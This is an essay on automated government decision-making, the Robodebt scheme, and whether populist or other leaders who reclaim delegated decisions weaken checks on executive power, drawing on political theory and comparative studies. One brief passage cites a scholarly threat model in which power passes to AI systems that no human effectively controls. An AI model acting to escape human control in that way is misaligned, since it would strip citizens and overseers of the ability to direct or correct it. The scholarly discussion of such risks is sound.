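# Who gains power when control is taken back from automated administration

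## The question and the argument to be tested

In automated administration, software makes or largely settles public decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit, who owes a fine and whose tax return is selected for further review. The software ranges from fixed rules to AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks with little supervision. Governments have handed over decisions like these for decades, often to save money, and politicians now campaign on taking them back. When one of them wins, someone has to take over the decisions, and it may not be the people who voted for the change.

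The Australian scheme that came to be called Robodebt is a well-documented case. The government began it in 2015 to recover money from people on welfare. Software compared the income they had declared to Centrelink, the benefits office, with the tax office's records, and raised debts "with little or no input from humans", according to RMIT's *Promise check*. The problem was that the software spread a year's income evenly across its fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost the job and properly claimed benefits until June, appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits. The government raised more than A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people, according to InDaily's *Inquiry to seek those responsible for 'cruel' Centrelink robodebt* (2022). Staff could not always stop an error they could see. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2022)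 quoted a Senate committee's account of a woman with a brain injury whose debt recovery should have paused during a review. Officials confirmed that the pause was on her record, but they could not override the automated process.

On 30 April 2022, three weeks before a general election, the opposition leader Anthony Albanese attacked the government for using "algorithms instead of people". He promised a public inquiry with wide powers in a joint release with a colleague, *Robodebt Royal Commission* (Albanese and Shorten, 2022). He won the election, and his government committed to putting humans "back at the centre" of services (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Government Response*, 2023).

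By then, though, the software was no longer making the decision. The scheme wound down between late 2019 and mid-2020 after a class action and a Federal Court finding that it was unlawful. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records that the department came up with the scheme and a minister took it to the budget. After the election the same agency, under a new name, went on recovering debts for ministers of a different party. Claimants did gain a settlement, which Albanese and Shorten put at A$1.8 billion, and a full public account of what had happened to them.

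They have less control over the next system. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reported that the royal commission asked in 2023 for a consistent legal framework for automation and a body to audit it. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the government moved towards such rules in July 2026. In September an independent MP, Kate Chaney, introduced her own bill, which OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists as still before parliament. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) complained of newer systems in which a reviewer can only order the software to decide again. That leaves affected people very little contestation, meaning the ability to challenge a decision and have it changed.

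Delegation means handing a decision to someone or something that the elected body does not direct case by case. No parliament votes on individual welfare debts, so every welfare state delegates. Technocracy is a narrower term for rule in which experts decide because of what they know rather than because they were elected. A central bank that sets interest rates is the usual example. Robodebt involved delegation but little technocracy, since its authority came from ministers rather than from anyone's expertise.

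The executive is the president or prime minister, the ministers and the departments under their orders. A check is a person or body that can block, delay, expose or reverse what the executive does, such as a court, an auditor, a second chamber or sometimes a clerk who refuses to go along. A populist leader claims to speak for the true people against a corrupt or remote elite, and experts and civil servants are easy to cast as that elite. Reclaiming means taking a delegated decision back from the experts, agency or system that held it. Populists do this, but so do leaders of ordinary parties, such as Albanese, whose quarrel was with a rival government rather than an elite.

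### From the counter to the system

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) gives the standard account of how software came to make such decisions, tracing the Dutch student grants office through three stages.

At the start, student grant officials decided case by case. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called such people street-level bureaucrats, meaning public employees who deal directly with citizens and have real latitude over what those citizens get. The officials knew most of their students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing. They might also give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

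Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, first to store files and print letters. But automating one step of a process meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials were left only to accept or reject what the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis call this the screen level. After a new law in 1986, clerks just typed in the forms and the computer made the decision. A person reviewed the case only if the student objected.

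From the mid-1990s students increasingly entered the data themselves, and even the typists began to disappear. At this system level nobody routinely handles individual cases. The remaining staff design and link the systems, manage output, or answer questions and complaints. Dutch speeding fines were automated in a similar way. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Afterwards a camera read the number plate and a computer sent a fixed fine, regardless of whether a sign had been missing.

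Bovens and Zouridis thought that discretion had moved to the designers, who must decide what a vague word in a statute means before they can program it. The grants office's designers programmed one reading of the travel-expense rules, which an administrative court later rejected. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), which updates the argument, reports that computers decided 77% of Dutch child-benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens filed each year. Ministers and top managers still formally controlled all of this, but after years of patching, the decision rules had become "virtually untraceable", even for the agencies' own IT experts.

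The account covers large offices that apply detailed rules to thousands of similar cases. Bovens and Zouridis left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. They noted that software handles if-then laws best and does badly with laws that require an official to weigh interests. AI probably reduces this limitation, because a language model can read a letter and apply a loosely worded standard, though it may do so badly. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026) describes agents taking on permits, benefits claims and document validation.

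The stages also coexist. Robodebt began near the system level with quite primitive software, a set of business rules that the royal commission called "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, by contrast, is testing an AI model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department says staff will make all the decisions, which would keep the process at the screen level.

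### Where a reclaimed decision can go

Campaign promises tend to be vague about who would receive control. In September 2026, the New Zealand Labour Party's *Making AI work for NZ* promised that decisions affecting people's lives would "remain accountable to people". The only recipients it named were a new Office of AI and a senior minister.

The most obvious recipient of power is a minister, because the departments already answer to one. Power can also go to the legislature. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) argues that the US executive should obtain congressional approval before it deploys advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Courts can also take back a decision, as Australia's Federal Court did, though they usually wait for someone to sue. Local government could gain power too, as Dutch municipalities have taken on a growing share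 of social security work. Finally, citizens can decide directly, through a referendum, an assembly or some other procedure.

An attempt to take back control of a decision can also fail completely. If the designers remain the only people who understand the rules, or a company keeps control of the model, a change of minister may alter less than voters expect.

### The argument

In February 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team in the Trump administration, was reportedly running government data through AI programs to look for savings. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, saw a danger that would outlast that episode. They argued that a new president's orders have little effect until civil servants change what they do. Civil servants act as "ballast" because there are so many of them and most outlast presidents. If AI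 replaces them, a leader can change the behaviour of the whole government at once, since swapping one model for another, or rewriting its instructions, is far easier than firing and replacing tens of thousands of people. An automated welfare programme could start to favour one group over another "with a single prompt change", and a leader could turn a regulator towards or away from any company on a whim.

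Schneier and Sanders thought that Congress would lose power as well. Written law always leaves room for judgement, and in a human civil service many people exercise that judgement. They granted that the same speed could let a new government carry out its voters' wishes. They were forecasting where a reported plan might lead, rather than describing an agency that already worked this way.

The evidence since then is mixed. The US government's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026, about half of them deployed or in pilot, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. Agencies classed 445 of these as high-impact, meaning they could shape a decision with legal or material consequences for a citizen. Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the Agriculture Department, said his agency no longer had the resources to keep a person in the loop,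 although he wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). A customs official at the same event defended human involvement. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs said AI would not replace the people who process claims (Robles 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*).

Joined to the history of revolts against experts, the warning becomes an argument with five premises:

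1. Revolts against expert rule have usually strengthened executives.
2. Officials able to refuse were part of what limited those executives.
3. AI administration would by default obey.
4. A leader who reclaims an automated state inherits the machine without the officials.
5. The result is worse than the delegation it replaced.

Strengthening an executive here includes executive aggrandisement, the step-by-step weakening of checks by an elected executive, usually through legal means. Refusal is an official's or AI system's open decision not to carry out an order. An obedient AI administration is one whose systems do public work and carry out whatever those in command order. The premises depend on one another. If officials seldom refused anything, their absence makes little difference, and the leader would still face refusals if the AI systems themselves refused unlawful orders. Even if the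 other four premises hold, judging the result to be worse requires a standard of comparison, since the delegation it replaced may have been bad too.

Every one of these claims has its opponents, and they are not the same people each time.

Those who doubt that revolts against automated administration mainly strengthen the executive can point to cases where checks on it grew after control was taken back. Australia's Albanese government claims to have strengthened such checks. Its response to the Robodebt royal commission lists an anti-corruption commission with powers to investigate ministers, a replacement for the administrative appeals tribunal and a commitment to a stronger ombudsman. The legal scholar Terry Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* finds better protection for individual rights but little that addresses the structural causes.

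Two kinds of critics question the value of officials who can refuse. Some see these officials as a danger. Bovens and Zouridis recount that Max Weber, Friedrich Hayek and Karl Popper saw the faceless official with discretion as the threat to a free society. Donald Trump makes a rougher version of the same complaint when he argues that the federal bureaucracy is unaccountable and nearly impossible to fire. Others think officials are a weak check. The royal commission found serious failings in the Australian public service, and Robodebt ran for years before a court ruled against it.

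Some lawyers and developers hope to keep AI from obeying every order. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) lists "law-following AI", with legal limits built into the model, as a possible remedy, but admits that someone still has to work out how to teach a model what following the law means. Companies may also set their own limits. In March 2026 a federal judge granted the AI developer Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its dispute with the US Defense Department, which had designated the company a supply chain risk.

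One objection to the claim that a leader would inherit the automated system without the officials is that the designers Bovens and Zouridis describe are officials too. They may be able to refuse orders, and a leader may find their untraceable rules hard to redirect. The Washington Examiner article makes a populist version of this objection, that AI is making the bureaucracy "unfireable". O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, instead expect that AI "will come for the federal workforce", under this administration or a later one.

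The claim that the result is worse has the most varied opponents. Supporters of the unitary executive, the American constitutional theory that all executive authority belongs to the president, can say that the whole nation elects the president while the clerks are unelected, so a machine that does what the president wishes is more democratic than what came before. Rozenshtein sets out this reasoning in order to reject it. People who worry about AI itself have a different objection. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve human interests partly because they need human labour and participation, and that power may pass to AI systems that no human effectively controls. Someone who fears that outcome most might rather have a bad leader control the machine than nobody.

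## What it means for citizens, and not a leader, to hold a decision

When Donald Trump assumed the presidency in January 2017, he said in his inaugural speech that he was taking power from Washington and "giving it back to you, the people". *The Populist Substantialization of Popular Sovereignty* (Urbinati, 2021) quotes the speech as an example of a leader treating his own victory as the people's return to power. Judging such a claim requires knowing what citizens must be able to do for a decision to be theirs.

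### Popular control

In *Democratic control*, Pettit (2013) holds that people control a state only if their influence over it is "individualized, unconditioned and efficacious" and moves it in a direction acceptable to them. Influence is individualized if each citizen has a share in it, unconditioned if it does not depend on the goodwill of whoever is in office, and efficacious if it is strong enough to change what the state does. Because the influence must also have a direction, a crowd that can wreck a policy but cannot steer it does not have control.

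Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, gives an example. You spend too much on impulsive weekends abroad, so you give a friend your passport and tell him to return it only with a week's notice. On Friday you ask for it and he refuses. He is interfering with you, but on your terms, so he does not dominate you. If he had taken the passport on his own initiative, the same refusal would be domination, even if it saved you as much money.

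No citizen can set a state's terms alone, because the others have to live under them too and will disagree about them. Pettit instead proposes a system of influence that is equally open to everyone and imposes constraints that anyone willing to live on equal terms with others could accept. He uses a "tough-luck" test to judge whether the system is strong enough. If a zoning decision reduces the value of your house, adequate control lets you regard the loss as bad luck, like storm damage. The control is too weak if you have reason to resent the loss as somebody's will imposed on you. According to a lecture handout on the theory, *Democracy what why how* (2025), the test allows officials some discretion as long as they face suitable constraints. The test is hard to apply because people can resent fair decisions and put up with unfair ones, so someone still has to argue about which resentments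 are reasonable.

Popular control of a decision, then, is an equal share for each citizen in a power to steer it, which officeholders cannot switch off.

### Having elected the leader

Voters can choose who governs and still have little say over any particular decision until the next election, though people often treat an election as if it gave them that control. *Delegative Democracy* (O'Donnell, 1994) named a type of government that rests on this idea. Its premise, quoted in *Unpacking Delegative Democracy*, is that the winner of a presidential election is "entitled to govern as he or she sees fit", limited only by the existing balance of power and the end of the term. (The delegation here runs from voters to a president, rather than from a parliament to an agency.) Such countries hold real elections and meet the usual minimum criteria for democracy, but they are weak in horizontal accountability,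 the ability of courts, legislatures and other public bodies to call the president to account.

Presidents often claim that by electing them, voters approved their policies. In a lecture published online by The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024), the political scientist Robert Dahl calls this presidential mandate a myth and credits Andrew Jackson with creating it. Jackson was the first American president to claim both that he uniquely represented the whole people and that his election showed they supported his policy. The inference is weak because people vote for a candidate for many reasons. An election victory reveals almost nothing about what voters think of the rules for housing benefit, for example.

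A mandate can also help a leader weaken the controls that would apply later, which is how executive aggrandisement works. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) identifies its defining feature: leaders either put each change to some sort of vote or have a freely elected official decree it, so they can present the change as the people's wish. An executive coup, in which an elected leader suspends the constitution outright, is quicker and much easier to recognise. Bermeo counted five in the 1990s, but only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger.

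Turkey is one of Bermeo's main cases of the slower method. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election and increased its share of the vote in 2007 and 2011. In 2004 his government changed the penal code so that prosecutors could charge journalists for discussing subjects the authorities considered controversial. In 2014 it gave the justice minister power to appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts. Some of the government's measures hit military and civilian elites whose democratic record was poor, and Bermeo reports that even critics saw "a democratizing edge" in them. At the time, a voter could reasonably have seen the early steps as popular control. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees clear signs of the same path in the United States under Trump's second presidency.

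### Agreeing with the leader

Pettit imagines a committee that governs a state and always decides on grounds that every citizen accepts as relevant. Even if its decisions are excellent, the committee dominates the citizens, because nothing prevents it from deciding on other grounds. People who approve of everything their president does are in the same position if withdrawing their approval would change nothing.

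Majority agreement has a further problem, which Pettit calls the discursive dilemma. Suppose three voters are considering a rise in housing benefit, and all accept that it is justified only if rents have outrun the benefit and the budget can bear the cost. Anna believes both conditions are met, Ben believes only the first is, and Carla believes only the second is. Each condition then has a majority behind it, but a majority also opposes the rise. A leader who promises to carry out the majority's will could cite a majority for either course. Either way some voters lose, and Pettit sees no good reason why they should regard the majority's will as really their own.

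Some leaders avoid the difficulty by claiming to be the people, which Urbinati calls representation as embodiment. Voters can see that an ordinary representative is separate from them, so they can watch and distrust her. A leader who embodies the people wants to close that gap, which would also remove the voters' reason to watch him. Urbinati accepts much of the populist complaint about private money in politics and a closed political class, but she argues that populists in power produce a leader who decides alone rather than returning power to the people.

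The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller described the same danger in a 2025 interview with Jonny Thakkar. He said populists claim that they alone represent the "real people", so anyone who disagrees may not belong to the people at all. Müller doesn't object to politicians talking about the popular will, as long as they accept that their claims about it could be wrong. Populists tend not to accept this, and if they lose, they conclude that somebody must have silenced the majority.

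Other scholars think this is too sweeping. *Populism and democracy* argues that populist movements' attitudes to intermediary bodies depend heavily on context. In the review *Constitutionalism after Populism*, Suteu (2022) welcomes a book by Mark Tushnet and Bojan Bugaric that rejects the idea that populists are anti-constitutional by definition. These scholars have a point, since a definition cannot establish how a particular government will behave. It is better to look for embodiment in a leader's conduct than to infer it from the label "populist".

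### Being consulted

A department can invite comments on a new benefit rule, receive 10,000 of them and publish the rule unchanged. Everyone could write in, so the influence was individualized. But it was entirely conditional, because the department decided whether the comments counted.

Digital politics has made it easier to consult citizens, but consultation still gives them control only when their answers have consequences that the leader cannot prevent. Urbinati describes new parties that promised to connect citizens directly with their leaders online and do away with the old party organisation. Without that organisation in between, members became more like an audience, and the leader became stronger.

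### Why experts and populists resemble each other

Caramani (2017), in *Will vs. Reason*, argues that technocracy and populism have a good deal in common, so taking a decision from experts and giving it to a populist leader is less of a reversal than it looks. Both assume that a society has one common interest and that somebody can discover it, whether experts through reasoning or populist leaders in the will of the people. On either view there is a right answer, so bargaining between groups is at best a waste of time, and the parties that do it get in the way.

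Under party government, several parties offer competing versions of the public interest and bargain over them, and voters can punish them at the polls for breaking their promises. Caramani's other two types, technocracy and populism, bind the decision-maker to no detailed programme. The technocrat assumes that voters lack the knowledge to instruct anyone, while the populist assumes that they have it. Yet the populist leader still takes over the whole decision and treats questions about the leader as questioning the people.

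Housing benefit shows what citizens lose, since tenants, landlords and taxpayers want different things from it. An expert may calculate the best rate and a leader may announce the rate that the people want, but neither needs to offer tenants anything in exchange for their votes. Caramani was comparing ideal types, and real governments mix them. He also sets out the case against parties, including the charges that they chase short-term popularity and have moved away from society towards the state. Citizens may lose little when a bad party is bypassed, but they also gain nothing if the decision only moves from one unaccountable trustee to another.

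### The case for a single elected commander

Many people would say that Pettit's standard is too demanding, because voters cannot follow thousands of administrative rules but can judge one person. If that person commands the whole executive, voters know whom to blame. Every extra veto gives some organised minority a chance to block what the majority voted for, and gives the leader an excuse. On this view, electing a leader with full command is the only form of popular control that works in a large country.

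The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule came close to this position in their 2011 book *The Executive Unbound*. According to The Nation's *Eric Posner's Democracy for the Few*, they argued that the American presidency had outgrown the founders' checks and that public opinion was nearly the only constraint left. They called excessive fear of concentrated power "tyrannophobia." The historian Samuel Moyn adds that legislators mostly do not want power and elites of both parties have promoted the presidency for its speed and effectiveness.

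An election is a single vote on every issue at once. In an electorate of 20 million, 100,000 benefit claimants are half of one percent, and they would seldom decide the result even if they all voted on benefits alone. According to IEET's summary, Pettit worries about the "sticky minority", a group that the majority repeatedly outvotes. Still, a minister whom everyone can name is easier to punish than a contractor nobody has heard of, and a veto held by an unelected judge is not popular control either.

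Public opinion also depends on other checks to be effective. The legal scholar Aziz Huq describes a standard sequence in which elected leaders first disable the courts or the legislature and then tilt elections, so that the opposition can compete but has little chance of winning. Whatever the constitutional case for presidential command, it gives citizens a fairly crude form of control, and the president is well placed to weaken it further.

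### Five tests

To find out who holds a particular decision, one can ask five questions:

1. Who sets the rule?
2. Who can block it before it takes effect?
3. Who can find out what it is and how it is working?
4. Who can reverse it afterwards?
5. What does it cost an ordinary person, in money, time and risk, to use any of these powers?

The first power concerns the direction of influence, and the second and fourth concern its strength. Nobody can use the other powers without the third. The fifth is included because a right that only people with lawyers can use is not equally shared.

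Imagine a system that decides 100,000 housing-benefit claims a year, and a new government that takes it back from the contractor who designed it. The government could let a minister edit the rules alone, require the legislature to approve every change, or let the minister draft changes that a citizens' panel can veto. The panel would have 50 members, chosen by lot, with a right to see the code and test results and to publish what they find. Courts and individual appeals stay the same in all three cases. In the table, 0 means that ordinary citizens have almost no control, 1 means some, usually through representatives, and 2 means a good deal.

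| Test | Minister edits alone | Legislature must approve | Citizens' panel can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rule | 0: minister | 1: minister drafts, legislators amend and approve | 0: minister |
| Who can block it | 0: nobody outside the department | 1: a majority of legislators | 2: the panel |
| Who can find out | 0: the department; claimants see only their own letters | 1: anyone can read the text, but not the code | 2: the panel, and anyone who reads its reports |
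| Who can reverse it | 0: minister, or a court if someone sues | 1: legislature, or a court if someone sues | 0: minister if the panel agrees, or a court if someone sues |
| Cost to an ordinary person | 0: a lawsuit, or a wait for the next election | 1: a letter to a legislator, who may ignore it | 1: a petition to the panel, which may ignore it |

The legislature and the panel both total five, but they would fail in different places. Suppose a rule about lodgers wrongly cuts 3% of awards, or 3,000 a year. If an appeal takes 20 hours and one household in ten makes one, at most 300 households a year get their money back by appealing.

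A minister acting alone could correct the rule the same afternoon, but nobody could make her do it. With the legislature in charge, an opposition member could raise the problem in public, although the correction would have to wait for a vote. Legislators might also miss the fault if the text were sound but the code were wrong, as happened when designers at the Dutch student grants office misread the travel-expense rules. The panel would have the best chance of catching the fault in testing. But if the rule was already in the system when the panel first met, its veto would not help and could even block the repair.

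The scores also depend on politics. If the governing party's legislators always vote as the minister tells them, the legislature's scores for setting and blocking rules fall to 0. The panel's score for blocking also falls to 0 if the minister picks its members. *Democracy what why how* warns that one group may capture a shared power for its own purposes, and recommends supermajorities that span conflicting sectors. The handout discusses control over constitutions, but a panel full of landlords would raise the same problem.

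### Two hard cases

A referendum gives mixed results on the tests when a leader has chosen the question, even though the citizens themselves decide. In 2010 Erdoğan put two dozen constitutional changes to Turkish voters as a single package. One of them let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. Voters could block the package, and doing so took only a trip to the polling station, so the referendum does very well on those two tests. But they had no part in writing the package, and someone who liked 20 of the changes and feared the other four could not vote on them separately. Voters also had no power to call a second referendum if they changed their minds, and they relied for information on a press that the government was already putting under pressure.

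A referendum can have consequences far beyond the question on the ballot, as one did in Ecuador. In 2007, 82% of voters backed President Rafael Correa's proposal for a constitutional assembly, which then forced the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over its work. A referendum that citizens can start by petition would give them much more control over setting and reversing the rule, even if the ballot paper were identical.

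In the second, more sympathetic case, the software refuses a widow housing benefit because it still counts her late husband's pension as income. A newspaper prints her story, and the minister overrules the system and has her paid by Friday. The result is right, but the minister alone decided it, nobody else could require or prevent it, and the widow got help only because a journalist took an interest. Most people would still call this putting a human back in charge. Suppose 400 other widows have had the same refusal. They cannot blame bad luck, because they have just seen that the minister can fix the problem when she chooses.

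The minister can still pay the first widow, because officials need some room for cases the rules did not foresee, and Pettit's test allows for it. Her decision becomes one that citizens hold if she publishes her reason, lets any widow in the same position rely on it, and pays the other 400 without waiting for newspapers to report their cases.

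## What populist governments have done to checks and participation

The argument's first premise is that revolts against expert rule have usually strengthened executives. The evidence is indirect, because political scientists have mostly collected data on populist leaders rather than on revolts against experts. If the premise is right, checks should weaken more under populists than under other elected leaders. Ordinary citizens should gain something in return, such as a larger part in politics, if what populists say about themselves is true.

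### Checks on the executive

*The Populist Harm to Democracy* (2018), by Jordan Kyle and Yascha Mounk for the Tony Blair Institute, covers 46 populist leaders or parties that held executive office in 33 democracies between 1990 and 2018. A leader counted as populist if he claimed that elites and outsiders were working against the "true people", that he was the voice of those people, and that nothing should stand in his way. Of these populists, 23% caused significant democratic backsliding, compared with 6% of other elected leaders. A fall of one point on Polity IV, an index that rates countries from -10 to 10, was enough to count as significant. Ideology made little difference, as civil liberties and political rights fell under five of 13 right-wing populist governments and five of 15 left-wing ones.

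Half of the populists amended or replaced their country's constitution, often to extend their time in office or weaken checks on their power. This figure is hard to interpret without the same figure for other leaders, who also amend constitutions.

The evidence on checks in particular is weaker than the headline numbers make it seem. Polity has a separate seven-point scale for how far bodies such as the legislature and the courts constrain the executive. When Kyle and Mounk compared each country only with itself at other times, they could not distinguish the average effect of a populist government on this score from zero. The effect did grow with time, however, as the score fell by about 0.03 points for each year that an ordinary leader stayed in office and by about 0.12 for each year that a populist stayed. Over eight years, that would be a drop of about a quarter of a point under an ordinary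 leader and nearly a full point under a populist. Part of this difference may arise because leaders who have disabled the courts find it easier to stay in office.

Other political scientists compared 18 Latin American and 29 European democracies from 1995 to 2018, using a less loaded definition of populism. They counted leaders as populist if they set a pure people against a corrupt elite and held that politics should express the people's general will. This gave them 30 populist presidents or prime ministers and 259 others. They measured democracy with scores from V-Dem, a project that typically asks five experts to rate each aspect of a country's democracy. Each year of populist rule lowered a country's electoral democracy score by about 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.09 over a five-year term. It lowered the liberal score, which covers individual rights and the limits set by courts and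 legislatures, by about 0.016 a year, or 0.08 over a term. Countries that started above about 0.85 showed no significant loss. The study's main weakness is the small number of populists, and it leaves out those who governed only as junior coalition partners.

Houle and Kenny (2016), in *The Political and Economic Consequences of Populist Rule in Latin America*, studied 19 states and found that populist governments tended to erode institutional and legal constraints on the executive. Countries do not elect populists at random, so they also used instrumental variables. This method requires a factor that makes a populist victory more likely but has no other effect on checks. Researchers can argue for the second condition but cannot fully prove it. The findings may also not apply to countries where parliament can remove the prime minister, because Latin America's systems are presidential.

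More recent work mostly agrees. Cole and Schofer (2023) found that liberal democratic institutions eroded quickly and severely under populists of every kind. Ruth-Lovell and Wiesehomeier (2025) observe in *Populism in Power and Different Models of Democracy* that scholars now concentrate on what populists do once in power. Magud, Spilimbergo and Werner (2026) covered 55 years in *Lessons from Populism in Latin America* and concluded that populist leaders weakened both institutions and the economy.

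This evidence supports a weaker premise than the one in the argument. Populists are about four times as likely as other leaders to damage democracy, but roughly three-quarters of them caused no backsliding recorded in Polity, so "usually" is too strong. Polity probably misses some cases. As of 2017 it showed no decline in Hungary, even though many scholars have written about the erosion of the rule of law there.

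### How often democracy survives

*Why Democracy Survives Populism* (Weyland, 2024) counts 40 populist governments in Latin America and Europe between 1985 and 2020, only seven of which led to authoritarian rule.

His earlier article, *Populism's Threat to Democracy* (2020), defines populism as a strategy in which a personalistic leader seeks or exercises power through direct, uninstitutionalised support from a large and varied following. It argues that such leaders destroy democracy only where two conditions coincide. The first is that institutions are weak, either because the law makes them easy to change or because powerful people can ignore the rules without punishment. Often a leader breaks the old rules to impose a new constitution, then enforces the new rules against the opposition.

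Hungary is an example of the fully legal route. In 2010, electoral rules that favoured the winner gave Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, 68% of the seats in the single-chamber parliament. The next year, parliament approved a new constitution that increased the prime minister's powers.

The second condition is an opportunity to win overwhelming support, either by overcoming an acute crisis or by distributing a huge income from oil or gas. Without such an opportunity, populists have seldom had enough backing to push aside the remaining obstacles. Other evidence from Latin America fits this part of the theory. Populist rule there did more harm to liberal democracy when income from natural resources was higher. Magud and colleagues also found that how long populists lasted depended on external conditions, especially the prices of a country's exports relative to its imports.

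Weyland counted cases by whether democracy survived, not by whether the executive gained power. A president can weaken the courts, rewrite the electoral law and still lose the next election. Democracy has then survived, but the executive was stronger for several years. Seven cases are also few enough that several pairs of conditions might fit them.

Weyland's most contested conclusion was that American democracy was safe. He argued that the US constitution was unusually rigid and that Donald Trump had faced neither an acute crisis nor a windfall. Matias López and Juan Luna challenged this in 2021, arguing that structural and cultural factors would make the country vulnerable. Weyland defended his view in *Why US Democracy Trumps Populism*. Both sides wrote before Trump's second term.

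How populists leave office also matters, because voters' ability to remove a leader is the most basic check. Populists took office 47 times between 1990 and 2014 in the Tony Blair Institute's data. Eight stepped down after losing a free and fair election, another eight respected a term limit, and 11 resigned under pressure or were impeached. Fourteen were still in power in 2018 and had been there for nine years on average. In *Prof. Corrales*, a European Center for Populism Studies interview, the political scientist Javier Corrales draws on work with Susan Stokes about how aspiring autocrats leave power. He argues that the record is more encouraging than many observers assume.

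### Whether citizens gained

Populists argue that in a very unequal country, the rich use constitutional limits to block the majority, so removing those limits gives power to people who never had it. On this view, a country could be better off despite a lower score for liberal democracy. If they are right, participation should rise, and perhaps redistribution as well.

Houle and Kenny found that participation rates in Latin America were no higher under populist governments or when populists were campaigning. They also found that even left-wing populists did not redistribute more than other democratic governments did.

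The comparison of 47 countries used a broader measure of participation, covering civil society, direct popular votes, and local and regional government. The researchers expected populists to improve this score but found no significant change in it, or in an equality score that covers rights, resources and access to power. In Latin America alone, there were signs that populists made both scores worse.

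In their study for the Tony Blair Institute, Kyle and Mounk chose not to measure turnout, for good reasons. A populist may attract new voters while discouraging opponents, which could leave the total unchanged. People may also vote because they fear the outcome, and they vote under dictatorships too. The study instead measured whether citizens had the rights that make participation meaningful. Populist rule was associated with declines of 7% in press freedom, 8% in civil liberties and 13% in political rights. But a free press and a protected opposition are themselves checks on government, or close to it, so these measures were likely to decline as the courts weakened. They also cannot show how many people participated.

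The best evidence in populists' favour concerns direct democracy. Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Rafael Correa in Ecuador both expanded the legal provision for popular votes and held more of them. *Are Latin American populists more likely to introduce direct democracy?* (Ruth-Lovell and Welp, 2023) began from the hypothesis that populist presidents would add such mechanisms more often than others, because popular sovereignty is central to their appeal. Statistical work on constitutional reform in the region supports a similar claim. It finds that majority parties that are populist or extreme, or that have weak organisations, tend to add both votes that citizens can start themselves and votes that the president can call when it suits him. The second kind gives the president another way to bypass the legislature.

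The Wilson Center's *Is Populism Really a Problem for Democracy?* credits populist parties with making democracy more representative, but says they undermined accountability when they had little interest in governing, or little aptitude for it, and policymaking moved elsewhere. Someone who sees people like herself in parliament for the first time has made a real gain, even if she has no more say over her housing benefit.

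The populist claim is that participation rises in the same places where checks fall. These researchers estimated the two effects separately, so their averages could hide a few countries where citizens gained overall from the exchange, though this does not seem to be the normal result.

### Problems with the comparisons

Populists tend to win in countries that are already in crisis, which makes it hard to tell how much they weaken checks themselves. If a country elects an outsider after its main parties collapse in a corruption scandal and its judges lose the public's trust, its courts might be weaker three years later whoever had won. Kyle and Mounk found that the average effect on checks became hard to detect when they compared each country with itself over time. That comparison removes permanent differences between countries, such as a long history of coups, but it does not remove the effects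 of a crisis that arrived just before the election.

Some of the association between populists and weak checks may come from how populism is defined and coded. If leaders must believe that nothing should stand in their way to count as populist, one who respects the courts is less likely to enter the data. The Tony Blair Institute began with names from articles on populism in 66 academic journals, then read the sources and consulted experts. Scholars probably write more about a president who attacks judges than about one who merely complains about the elite. Weyland's definition has a similar difficulty, since a leader who relies on direct, uninstitutionalised support is already in tension with institutions. The comparison of 47 countries was less exposed to this problem, because a leader can believe in a pure people and a corrupt elite and still obey a court. However, its scores relied on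 expert judgement, and experts who dislike a government may mark it down.

Few populists campaign against experts as such, which is the biggest difficulty for the argument about technocracy. The Tony Blair Institute's *Populists in Power Around the World* (2018) sorted populists into three types by how they framed the conflict between the true people and outsiders. When the institute updated the database in 2020, populism that stoked cultural divisions had become the most common form. Populism that promised to transform the economy had declined since the early 2010s, while populism focused on issues such as corruption had stayed roughly constant. Populists of any type might target central bankers or benefits officials, but seldom as their main opponents.

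The comparison group of non-populists is also a problem, because it would include ordinary party leaders who take a decision back from an agency or a computer, as Anthony Albanese promised to do in Australia. If such leaders also strengthen the executive, the difference between the two groups will understate the effect of reclaiming control. If they tend to restore checks, the figures for populists will make reclaiming control look worse than it is.

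### What populists do to the civil service

*A Costly Commitment*, by Bellodi, Morelli and Vannoni, explains how a leader who never campaigned against experts can end up fighting them. When voters stop trusting politicians, they want promises that are simple enough to check, such as a wall or a guaranteed income. Populists make such promises and try to keep them whatever the circumstances. When expert officials point out that there isn't enough money or the plan won't work, the leader has a reason to replace them.

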